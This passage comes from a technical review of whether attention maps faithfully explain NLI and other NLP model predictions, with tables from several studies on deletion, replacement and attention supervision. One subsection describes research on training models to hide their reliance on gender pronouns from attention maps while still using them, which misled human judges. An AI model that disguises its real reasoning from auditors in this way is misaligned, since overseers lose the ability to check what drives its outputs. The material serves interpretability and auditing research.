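| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Best of many random sets | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

For the last row, they tried up to about 1,000 random sets of words per pair and kept the one with the best score. The ordinary model was usually slightly more confident when given only this fraction of the words than when given the whole pair. The retrained model was 15 points less confident with the best sets than with the whole pair. A set of words can therefore get a nearly perfect sufficiency score because an ordinary model happens to be overconfident on it.

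However, the retrained model isn't a neutral standard for natural language inference (NLI). If its training data includes the fragment "sleeping" with the label "contradiction", the model learns to predict labels from single words of the hypothesis, which may strengthen the shortcuts that an explanation is supposed to expose.

### Comparing attended words with random words

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and try to distinguish the effect of losing evidence from the effect of damaging the text. Their framework, ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), keeps the top 20% of an input's words and either deletes the others or replaces them. The replacements come from other examples in the same dataset, with words that suggest a label filtered out, so the text keeps its original length. ICE then repeats the test with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If broken text lowers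 the model's confidence regardless of which words remain, confidence should also fall with the random sets.

ICE measures how much of the original prediction survives:

retained signal = (s(kept words) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input))

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. Subtracting the score for an empty input removes the model's prior preference for a label. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and attention selects *gorgeous* and *seductive*. The score is 0.72 with the other words deleted and 0.50 for the empty input, so the retained signal is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. If that is higher than the retained signal for 46 of the 50 random sets, attention has a win rate of 92%.

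With replacement, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61. The retained signal drops to 39% and the win rate to 68%, although the explanation hasn't changed.

For a single text, a win rate of 92% does not reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold. ICE computes a p-value by adding one to the number of random sets that do at least as well and dividing by 51. At 92%, four of the 50 random sets do at least as well, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. Averages over a whole dataset are more informative.

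Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with up to 500 examples per dataset. They averaged attention over all layers and heads. The win rates on e-SNLI, in percent, were:

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradients, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| LFM2 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
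| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Mistral | 71.1 | 67.5 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 65.5 | 55.2 |

For Llama 3.2, attention looks like one of the best explanations in the table when words are deleted, but it does worse than random words when they are replaced. Gradients still beat random words 83.4% of the time under replacement, so replacement doesn't make every explanation of this model fail. For Qwen, attention beats random words about 77% of the time under both interventions, so the result doesn't depend on whether words are deleted or replaced.

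Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Across four datasets and seven models, switching from deletion to replacement moved attention's win rate across this threshold in only five of 28 comparisons. The only such change on e-SNLI was for Llama 3.2. On long film reviews, Llama 3.1 moved in the opposite direction, from 52.5% to 75.3%. The other three changes were only six to eight points, and sampling error could account for part of that, since the 95% confidence interval for the 86.4% figure runs from 82.1% to 90.7%.

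For six of the seven models, attention beat random word selection on e-SNLI under both interventions. This is better than its results in *ERASER*, but random selection is a weak baseline because it includes articles and punctuation, which rarely decide a label. Even selecting the rarest words, which uses no information from the model, easily beat it in Tongloy and colleagues' deletion test. A method could therefore often beat random selection in ICE by favouring content words, without identifying the words the model used.

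ICE's win rates also test only sufficiency, not comprehensiveness.

### A faithful explanation of a bad prediction

GPT-2's results show that a high win rate can mean little. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts for e-SNLI, and GPT-2's accuracy was between 31% and 34% with all of them, about the same as guessing. But its attention had a win rate of 63.7% with one prompt and 95.5% with another, and the win rate of its gradients ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. Which words changed the output may have depended more on the wording of the prompt than on whether the premise entailed the hypothesis.

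Fayyaz and colleagues found a related problem when they masked the words an explanation had selected and checked whether the model changed its answer. Without fine-tuning, their models were also close to chance on e-SNLI, and some gave nearly every example the same label. Masking can't reveal much about a model that answers "neutral" whatever the input. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low accuracy caused many of the inconclusive faithfulness results in earlier work, and they include misclassified examples in their own tests. Some of the other models in the ICE table may have had the same problem, because Basu and Chakraborty also used them without fine-tuning.

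In GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between the win rate and the overlap with human highlights was between −0.04 and 0.04 for both attention and gradients. With 351 to 493 pairs in each comparison, the test would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but it could have missed a weaker one. GPT-2's results add little evidence because it can't do the task, so there is no reason to expect its output to depend on the words people mark.

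ICE comes from one group and covers only two ways of scoring words in language models. The models it tests have at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current models. Averaging over all heads may also understate how informative attention is, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting the heads separately predicted the effects of deletion much better.

Two other groups have run similar tests in 2026, though not on NLI. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, set the vectors of selected words to zero in Llama 3.1 and recorded the probability of the correct next word. Their total score is the average probability when only the top-ranked words remain, minus the average when those words are missing:

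| Ranking | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradients | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Averaged attention beat gradients and random rankings on all three datasets, and it beat rollout, which was meant to improve on it. Its lead over random rankings was largest in reading comprehension, where a single passage usually contains the answer, and much smaller in film reviews, where the evidence is spread out. Jantsch and colleagues propose a method that traces the output backwards through the model, and it did better than attention on every dataset.

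Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and so preserves more of the prediction. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept about 17. Sufficiency, where higher is better, was 0.132 for random scores and 0.052 for attention.

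Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Last-layer attention then beat random scores on their version of sufficiency, averaging 0.49 against 0.43 for one model and 0.46 against 0.37 for the other across five datasets. On comprehensiveness, attention and random scores were about equal. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. This is hard to reconcile with the results from ICE, which keeps a fifth of the words, but the two tests differ in their datasets, ways of choosing words and versions of attention, so it is hard to say which difference explains the discrepancy.

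### Faithfulness relative to an intervention

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the intervention used to test it. Their results also allow a more modest conclusion. Llama 3.2 performed one computation when it labelled a complete pair, and later changes to the text could not alter that computation. If faithfulness means accuracy about that computation, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, then an explanation's faithfulness stays the same whether researchers delete or replace words, and the two methods provide different, imperfect evidence about it.

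This reply is less helpful than it looks, because saying that an output depended on a word already implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and deleting the word is a different comparison from replacing it. On this view, "attention is faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the change. For Llama 3.2, the complete version would be two compatible claims, that the attended words usually preserve the prediction better than random ones when the other words are deleted, and that they usually don't when the other words are replaced with unrelated ones.

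Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two interventions and treating disagreement between their results as uncertainty. That is sensible when nobody knows which intervention suits the question, but agreement doesn't prove the results are right, since two unnatural interventions can mislead in the same direction. Sometimes the question makes the appropriate intervention clear. For example, deleting a clause is the appropriate way to find out whether a model would still reject a document without it.

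For a model that generates text, researchers must also decide what to measure after removing or replacing a word. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a faithfulness test has to change the parts of the input that the explanation covers and re-score the same quantity that the explanation is meant to account for. After deleting *swims*, researchers could measure the probability of the original answer with the model's intermediate steps held fixed, or they could let the model write new steps first. An explanation might predict one of these results well and the other badly.

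A stricter proposal accepts only the kinds of intervention used in the model's training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, first applied it to classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half of the examples had a random share of their words masked, anywhere from none to all. They then ran a statistical test for signs that the masked test inputs were still out of distribution for the model. Earlier researchers had instead retrained a model after removing the supposedly important words, which takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one being explained.

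Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to pretraining and turn it into a definition. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, and their 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so a mask is a familiar sign that information is missing. They call an explanation faithful relative to a family of interventions if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the explanation predicts the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

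|actual change in the output score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second, validity, is that training has prepared the model for those interventions.

The choice of family makes a large difference in NLI. Suppose that masking either *swims* or *sleeping* lowers the score for "contradiction" by 3, because the conflict needs both words. Masking both also lowers the score by about 3, since masking one already removes the conflict. An explanation that gives each word an importance of 3 and adds them up would predict a fall of 6, so it is faithful relative to masking one word at a time but not relative to masking two.

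This test can't yet be applied to a plain attention map, because a weight of 0.67 doesn't predict any particular change in the output score. The test first needs a rule for converting weights into effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' fitted coefficients are one such rule, and they can be checked for agreement. But they would still fail the validity condition for an ordinary language model that never learned to handle blocked words.

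Basu and Chakraborty object to fine-tuning a model to test it, because the result describes the altered model, not the one people use. That objection doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because the model with the masks is the one the company built for use. But the definition then can't be used to judge explanations of Llama 3.2 or Qwen by masking or deletion.

Ordinary NLI training does prepare a model for edits that turn one normal sentence pair into another. Changing "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" to "Wet brown dog sleeps near camera" produces a sentence much like those in SNLI. If the model still answers "contradiction", its answer probably didn't depend on the dog being awake. But the result depends on the substitute. Changing *swims* to *runs* shouldn't change the label, so *swims* may matter a great deal compared with *sleeps* and not at all compared with *runs*. A heat map can't show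 this difference because it uses only one shade for each word.

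## Training attention to point at chosen words

A network learns how to distribute its attention, so a developer who wants a different heat map can train the network to produce one. The usual method is to add a term to the training loss that rewards attention on some words or penalizes it on others. Experiments clearly show that this can make the map match human highlights better. It can also make the network's predictions more accurate, but the improvement is usually small and doesn't always appear. There is little evidence that it makes the map a more faithful account of those predictions.

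### A target built from human explanations

Stacey and colleagues used e-SNLI to train BERT's attention. They gave each token i a value eᵢ of 1 if it belonged to a word in the written justification, and 0 otherwise, ignoring function words. Dividing by the total turns these values into a target that sums to 1, as attention weights do:

dᵢ = eᵢ / Σₖ eₖ

In the pair about the swimming dog, the justification contains *dog*, *sleeping* and *swims*. *Dog* occurs in both sentences, so four tokens each get a target of 0.25.

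They built a second target from the highlights and averaged it with the target from the justification. Where only the hypothesis had highlights, as in neutral pairs, they used the justification target alone, which encouraged the model to attend to both sentences.

Training then minimizes

L = L_NLI + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

L_NLI is the ordinary loss for predicting labels, H is the number of attention heads trained this way, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The weight aₕᵢ is the attention from [CLS], the extra token that BERT's classifier reads, to token i in head h of the last layer.

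For the dog pair, a head that puts all its weight on the final full stop has a squared error of 1.25. Putting all the weight on *sleeping* lowers the error to 0.75, and spreading it evenly over the four target tokens lowers the error to 0. A head that splits its weight between *swims* and *sleeping* still has an error of 0.25 because it puts no weight on *dog*, even though *dog* doesn't help distinguish a contradiction from an entailment here. The target contains every content word the annotator needed to write a sentence, including words that only identify the subject.

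BERT's last layer has 12 attention heads. Stacey and colleagues trained each in turn to see which benefited most, then compared training different numbers of heads. Training the best three worked better than training all 12, perhaps because heads have different functions and giving them all the same target interferes with some of them.

### How the maps changed

Training all 12 heads on the target raised the share of the last layer's attention that went to the premise and the separator after it from 22.9% to 50.9%. The training also affected the layer below, which had no target of its own, raising the premise's share of its attention from 31.1% to 54.2%.

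Training three heads also raised the share of attention on nouns from 28.1% to 43.5% and lowered the share on punctuation from 14.2% to 7.7%. In the ordinary model, a full stop received the most attention of any token in 18% of pairs.

To compare the maps with human highlights, Stacey and colleagues selected the words whose average weight across the three heads exceeded a threshold. The training raised F1 from almost zero to 56.9% on the premise and from 49.8% to 69.1% on the hypothesis. The scores after training are also higher than LIME's in Thorne and colleagues' comparison, but LIME was not trained on human explanations.

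After training, *man* most often received the highest weight, followed by *outside*, *woman* and *people*. Thorne and colleagues' tagger also tended to select words that annotators often mark but that rarely decide a label. A better match with the highlights may therefore partly reflect the annotators' habits.

A model can also attend to the right words and give the wrong answer. In one pair, the premise mentions a big grin and the hypothesis is that someone is happy. The trained model attended to *grin* and *happy*, the two words that make the pair an entailment, but still answered "neutral", as the ordinary model did.

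### Whether the model improves

The table shows the accuracy that Stacey and colleagues measured, averaged over 25 random seeds. They trained the models only on SNLI.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | With trained attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
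| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gain on SNLI is about 39 more correct answers among 9,824 pairs. It is small but statistically reliable, as are the gains on SNLI-hard and MultiNLI. The gain on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for the number of test sets. On ANLI, whose pairs people wrote to be difficult for models, both versions of BERT did no better than guessing among three labels.

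SNLI-hard consists of the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a larger gain there is consistent with the trained model using the premise more. More attention on the premise doesn't establish this by itself. One could test it by replacing the premises, as Ignatev and colleagues did, and checking whether the trained model keeps its original answer less often than the ordinary model does.

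Any extra constraint on a network can improve it by reducing overfitting. To rule this out, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target values among the words of each sentence. Accuracy fell to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, below the ordinary model's scores, and dropped by about a point on MultiNLI. Because they shuffled each sentence separately, the targets still assigned the same total weight to the premise. Moving attention to the premise was therefore not enough, and it mattered which words received high target values.

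This control doesn't show how much of the information in the explanations the model needed. The real targets fall mostly on content words, and shuffling often moves them onto articles and punctuation. Training with a target that gave equal weight to every noun, verb and adjective would show whether the model learned anything more specific than to attend to content words.

The benefit was smaller for DeBERTa, a later and stronger transformer, whose accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%. Not everyone has found a benefit on e-SNLI. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the attention of their LSTM networks on the highlights, the maps became more plausible but the networks labelled pairs less well. They blame the annotation rules, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences share. A network may need those words to detect that both sentences describe the same scene.

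Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried a similar method on four small transformers. On e-SNLI, they divided each model's F1 with trained attention by its F1 without it. The ratios were 1.00 for BERT and Pythia, 0.99 for GPT-Neo and 0.98 for ModernBERT. The BERT ratio is consistent with the earlier result, since a gain of 0.40 points on a score near 90 is a ratio of 1.004, and a difference that small could easily fail to show up in an average of three runs. Still, these ratios suggest the method has no large benefit for NLI.

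BERT gained most on a different task, recognizing whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic absent from the training data. Its F1 rose by 14%, while the other three models did 3% to 7% worse. Whether human explanations help therefore seems to depend on both the task and the model.

### Attention targets for reasoning models

*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) trains the attention of language models that write out their reasoning, using targets that come from a model instead of human annotators. The method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, tries to solve a mathematics problem. The other, the teacher, receives the student's attempt together with a verified solution. Training pushes the student's next-token predictions and its last-layer attention, averaged over heads, towards the teacher's.

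The teacher can attend to the solution, which the student isn't given. Arib and colleagues therefore remove the teacher's attention weights on the solution and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the teacher's weights are 0.6 on the solution, 0.3 on a condition in the problem and 0.1 on an earlier step, the student's target is 0.75 for the condition and 0.25 for the step.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems:

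| Model | Before training | Trained on predictions only | Trained on predictions and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 |

These gains are much larger than those for NLI. Part of the improvement over training on predictions alone may come from greater stability, since training on predictions alone left the 4-billion-parameter model worse than it started. The attention term also kept responses from growing longer, as they did without it. But the combined training did more than prevent damage, since all three models beat their starting scores by 4 to 8 points.

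*OISD* (2026) describes a related method that uses the attention pattern of a model's final layer as the target for a shallower layer. Training moves the shallower layer's attention towards that target when a response receives a high reward, and away from it when the reward is low.

Either method can work even if its target is a poor explanation. The teacher's weights may fall on attention sinks or on positions whose vectors contain information from other words, and copying them could still help the student. Better mathematics scores are evidence that attention is a useful training signal, but a reader can't tell from them which parts of a problem an answer depended on.

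### Attention trained away from words a model uses

The kind of loss that trains attention towards the words people would choose can also train it away from words that would look bad. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) penalized attention on a chosen set of words while training models to make accurate predictions.

They used tasks in which the models needed those words to do well. In one, a model had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, which was labeled using the pronouns in the text. With the pronouns removed, no model got more than about 73% right. When the pronouns were left in but BERT was penalized for attending to them, it got 99.9% right while giving them less than a thousandth of a percent of its attention. It must therefore have used the pronouns, even though they were practically invisible on its heat map.

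Other tasks included judging film reviews followed by an irrelevant sentence, predicting university admissions from reference letters, and translating from English into German. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The clearest exceptions were two small models for film reviews, which became much less accurate when the penalty moved their attention off the review. BERT lost almost no accuracy on the same task.

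Pruthi and colleagues also identified how some of the models did this. In an LSTM network, the encoder passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training, the network still classified over 99% of biographies correctly.

A simpler network had no encoder to move the information, so training instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which offset their low weights. Setting the pronouns' weights to zero in this network reduced accuracy to about 50%, although they had received less than 4% of the attention. A score based on vector length, like Kobayashi and colleagues', would probably reveal the longer vectors but not information moved by an encoder.

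To test whether such maps mislead people, Pruthi and colleagues showed them to three graduate students. The maps came from models that classified people as physicians or surgeons from short biographies. The researchers had chosen the data so that gender helped to predict the answer, and the models were about three percentage points more accurate with gender words than without them. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, but none when they saw the manipulated ones.

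The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary maps scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Maps from an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00, because they usually highlighted a single uninformative word. The manipulated maps were more convincing than the adversary's because they still highlighted relevant words such as *medicine*.

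Three judges are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the result is unsurprising because a person who sees only the attention map cannot tell what it omits. An auditor would learn more by changing "Ms." to "Mr." and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Whether supervision changes what a model relies on

A trained attention map can mislead even if nobody intends it to. In BERT, the position that the classifier reads collects information through 11 layers before the last one, and keeps it when the last layer adds more. A model's last-layer attention could therefore match its training target while the model bases its answer on information from earlier layers. Stacey and colleagues describe their trained model as more interpretable, but they did not test whether its answers depended more on the words it attended to.

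Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this for film reviews. They trained a transformer's last-layer attention to focus on words that people had highlighted, then ranked the words with other importance measures. If the model had learned to rely on the highlighted words, these measures should also have ranked them higher. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one, so random rankings would score 50. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through all the layers.

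| Measure | Ordinary model | Last-layer attention trained | Rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Training the last layer's attention more than doubled its score, but three of the other four measures hardly changed. Pushing the attention even closer to the highlights raised its score to 87.6, while DecompX's score fell slightly, to 57.6. Training had changed the attention map much more than the model's use of the words.

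The model's F1 on reviews from other sources still rose slightly, from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly. A gain in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a model has started to rely on the words in the target.

For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues required attention rollout to match the highlights closely. The highlighted words then ranked higher on every measure, so the model probably did rely on them more. But the model's F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original kind of review, and it also fell on all four datasets from other sources. The highlights apparently left out words that the model needed. This could be a bigger problem in NLI, where the highlights for neutral pairs leave out the whole premise.

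These experiments used one model and one task, and importance measures can be wrong. Supervision may also have a deeper effect in NLI, since attention in the layer below shifted as well in Stacey and colleagues' model. But Kamp and colleagues found no sign of greater reliance when they tested BERT and Pythia on several tasks, including e-SNLI. If the models had learned from training to rely on the highlighted words, their predictions from those words alone should have moved closer to their predictions from the full text, but on average they didn't.

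Results on hate speech are more mixed. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads to focus on the words that annotators had marked. A score for overlap with those words rose from 0.130 to 0.539, while accuracy barely changed, from 69.0% to 69.6%. They call the new explanations more faithful, and sufficiency did improve, from 0.057 to −0.013, which means the attended words alone preserved the prediction better. But comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417, which means removing those words affected the prediction slightly less than before. The other 143 heads were not trained to focus on the marked words and could still pass other information to the classifier.

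The target is also open to dispute. In the English dataset that Eilertsen and colleagues used, annotators often marked different words in the same post, and the usual target is the words that a majority marked. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, repeated the training with every word that any annotator had marked. Overlap fell from 0.539 to 0.484, but comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.417 to 0.428. On a Portuguese dataset, the same change lowered both scores, with comprehensiveness falling from 0.454 to 0.259. They used only one random seed, so small differences mean little, but choosing a target that gives higher overlap doesn't ensure a more faithful attention map.

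## How attention improved the justifications generated for e-SNLI

A network can also use attention while writing an explanation, which readers then see instead of the weights. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained three networks on e-SNLI to produce both a label and a written justification. The network with attention wrote correct justifications most often, but it labelled pairs no more accurately than a matching network without attention.

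### Two orders for the label and the justification

The three networks share an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, a BiLSTM, reads each sentence separately and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each word. It then reduces the sentence to a single vector by max-pooling, which keeps the highest value of each number across all the words. If the vectors at *dog* and *swims* were (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1), the pooled vector would be (0.9, 0.8). If u is the pooled vector for the premise and v the one for the hypothesis, the network combines them as

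f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

where ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. The decoder, an LSTM, writes the justification one word at a time, choosing from about 12,000 words. It starts from f and receives f again at every step, together with the previous word.

In the predict-then-explain network, a classifier predicts the label from f, and the decoder receives that label as its first word. During training it receives the correct label instead. The network learns both tasks at once by minimizing

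L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_justification

The second loss adds up errors over every word of the justification, so it is much larger than the first, and α balances the two. Camburu and colleagues chose an α of 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on the validation set. On the test set, the network labelled 83.96% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same network trained on labels alone, so training it to write justifications barely reduced its accuracy.

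The other two networks generate the justification first, without being given a label. A separate classifier then predicts the label from this text alone. This works because justifications in e-SNLI usually indicate the label. When given human-written justifications, the classifier predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly.

Other datasets might not allow this. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it also explains why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". The e-SNLI annotators mostly avoided this problem by wording their justifications differently for each label. Justifications from language models also help predict the label, but less than human-written ones do. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), human-written justifications raised the accuracy of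 e-SNLI classifiers by an average of 29 percentage points, while those from GPT-4o raised it by 17 to 19.

### How the decoder uses attention

Without attention, the decoder receives the same f for every word of the justification, so f has to contain everything about the two sentences that the decoder might use for any word. Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention to remove this kind of bottleneck from translation. Max-pooling makes the problem worse, because neighbouring numbers in the pooled vector can come from different words.

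The attention network keeps the vectors of all the individual words as well. It has two attention modules with the same design but separate parameters, one for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Before the decoder writes word t, the premise module scores each premise word against what the decoder has written so far, and a softmax turns the scores into weights αₜᵢ. The hypothesis module does the same for its own sentence and produces weights βₜⱼ. With hᵢ for the premise vectors and gⱼ for the hypothesis vectors, the two averages are

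pₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢhᵢ

qₜ = Σⱼ βₜⱼgⱼ

The decoder uses both averages to choose the next word. It then updates its internal state, and the modules compute new weights for the word after that.

Suppose the decoder is justifying the label for the pair about the swimming dog and has written "A dog cannot be". The hypothesis module can put most of its weight on *sleeping*, which makes that word easy to produce. After the decoder adds "sleeping while he", the premise module can move its weight to *swims*. A decoder without attention would have to recover both words and their order from f.

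Each row of the heat map shows the weights for one word of the justification, so the weights don't align the premise with the hypothesis. No weight connects *swims* directly to *sleeping*, so the network has to relate the two words elsewhere. We also can't tell from the weights which sentence mattered more for a given word, because each module's weights sum to 1 at every step.

### What the attention modules changed

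Camburu and colleagues averaged label accuracy, perplexity and BLEU over five random seeds. For one seed, they also graded the justifications for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving the same partial credit for incomplete answers as when they checked the human justifications.

| Network | Label accuracy (%) | Perplexity | BLEU | Correct justifications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96 | 10.58 | 22.40 | 34.68 |
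| Explain first, without attention | 81.59 | 8.95 | 24.14 | 49.80 |
| Explain first, with attention | 81.71 | 6.10 | 27.58 | 64.27 |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of attention. Those networks had the same encoder, decoder size and training objective, and Camburu and colleagues selected both for low perplexity. The predict-then-explain network had a smaller decoder and learned to label pairs while learning to generate justifications, and Camburu and colleagues selected it for label accuracy without considering its justifications. The rise from 34.68% to 49.80% could come from any of these differences as well as from the change of order.

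Perplexity measures how well a network predicts the justifications that people wrote. Without attention, the perplexity was 8.95, which means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as choosing among about nine equally likely words. Attention reduced this to about six, which makes the human wording of a ten-word justification about 46 times as probable. The perplexities barely varied between random seeds, so the improvement is not due to a lucky training run.

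The evidence about correctness is weaker because it comes from so few pairs. If the 100 graded justifications were independent and each were simply right or wrong, the standard error of the gain would be

√[(0.498 × 0.502 + 0.643 × 0.357) / 100] ≈ 0.069

The gain of 14.5 percentage points would then have a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 28 points.

But Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), defines the score as the percentage of correct justifications among the pairs that the network labelled correctly, rather than among all 100. Predict-then-explain labelled 80 pairs correctly, so its 34.68% corresponds to about 27.7 points out of 80. Camburu doesn't give the number for the other two networks, but their overall accuracy suggests about 82 each. With 80 pairs per network, the interval widens to about −1 to 30 percentage points, and the gain is no longer quite significant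 at the usual level.

The interval should narrow again because partial scores vary less than scores of 0 and 1 with the same average, and because the networks justified labels for many of the same pairs. A pair that is easy for one network is probably easy for the other. If both networks had justified labels for the same 80 pairs, for example, and their scores had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 2 to 27 points. Attention therefore probably made the justifications more correct, but by an uncertain amount. None of these intervals accounts for differences between seeds or between graders.

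It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on attending to the right words. The attention modules give the decoder access to the individual word vectors and add trained parameters, and either change might help by itself. A comparison with a network that averages the word vectors with equal weights would help separate these effects from the benefit of learned weights.

Label accuracy rose by only 0.12 points, less than it typically varied between seeds. One likely reason is that the classifier can recognize a label from the form of a justification even when its content is wrong. In one example, the premise described a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis was that a man is eating a sandwich. The attention network wrote that nobody can look "at a medical and a book at the same time". This justification earned no points, but it has the form of a contradiction,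 and the classifier gave the correct label.

### Why BLEU was a poor guide

BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a generated text shares with human-written reference texts. e-SNLI has three human justifications for each test pair, so Camburu and colleagues could score the third against the other two. The human justifications scored 22.51, and those from the predict-then-explain network scored 22.40. Yet only about a third of the network's graded justifications were correct, compared with about 90% of the human ones in an earlier sample. The attention network scored well above people on BLEU but made many more mistakes.

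A justification can share most of its words with a reference and still be wrong. In one pair, three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The explain-first network without attention wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station", which doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Changing "putting" to "coming" would have made the justification correct, but it earned no points. People can also justify the same label in very different words, which lowers the BLEU scores of good justifications.

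Later studies support the decision to rely on human graders. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), Schuff, Yang and colleagues collected 500 ratings for each of seven models on 100 e-SNLI pairs. The models with the highest and lowest BLEU scores were 10.17 points apart, but human ratings of their justifications didn't differ significantly. For tasks that combine images and text, *e-ViL* (2021) compares several automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The highest correlation was only 0.293.

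Attention raised the BLEU score by 3.4 points, but this is weak evidence that the justifications improved, because BLEU measures how closely they match the annotators' phrasing. Perplexity has a similar limitation, since it improves when a network better predicts that phrasing. The manual grades measure correctness more directly, but they cover far fewer pairs.

Schuff and colleagues also tested attention in the encoder. They replaced the encoder of the predict-then-explain network with that of ESIM, which uses attention to align the premise and hypothesis, and used word vectors from BERT. Label accuracy rose from 84.21% to 89.20%, but BLEU hardly changed, from 19.77 to 19.71. By contrast, attention in the decoder improved the justifications but not the labels in the 2018 experiment. The comparison is imperfect because Schuff and colleagues changed the word vectors too, and because BLEU can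 miss real improvements. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a better encoder does little to improve the wording of a justification if the decoder has to work from one fixed vector.

### Justifications written from the hypothesis alone

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label about two-thirds of SNLI pairs correctly. Camburu and colleagues tested whether the hypothesis alone is also enough to write a correct justification. They trained one network to write justifications from it and another, with the same encoder, to predict labels. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 labels right, but the justifications earned only 6.83 points.

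The pair about the dog suggests why. The word *sleeping* is a clue to contradiction, so a network without access to the premise might generate "A dog cannot be sleeping while he runs." That sentence is well formed and would suit many contradictions in SNLI, but the dog in this premise is swimming. A correct justification requires a detail that isn't in the hypothesis.

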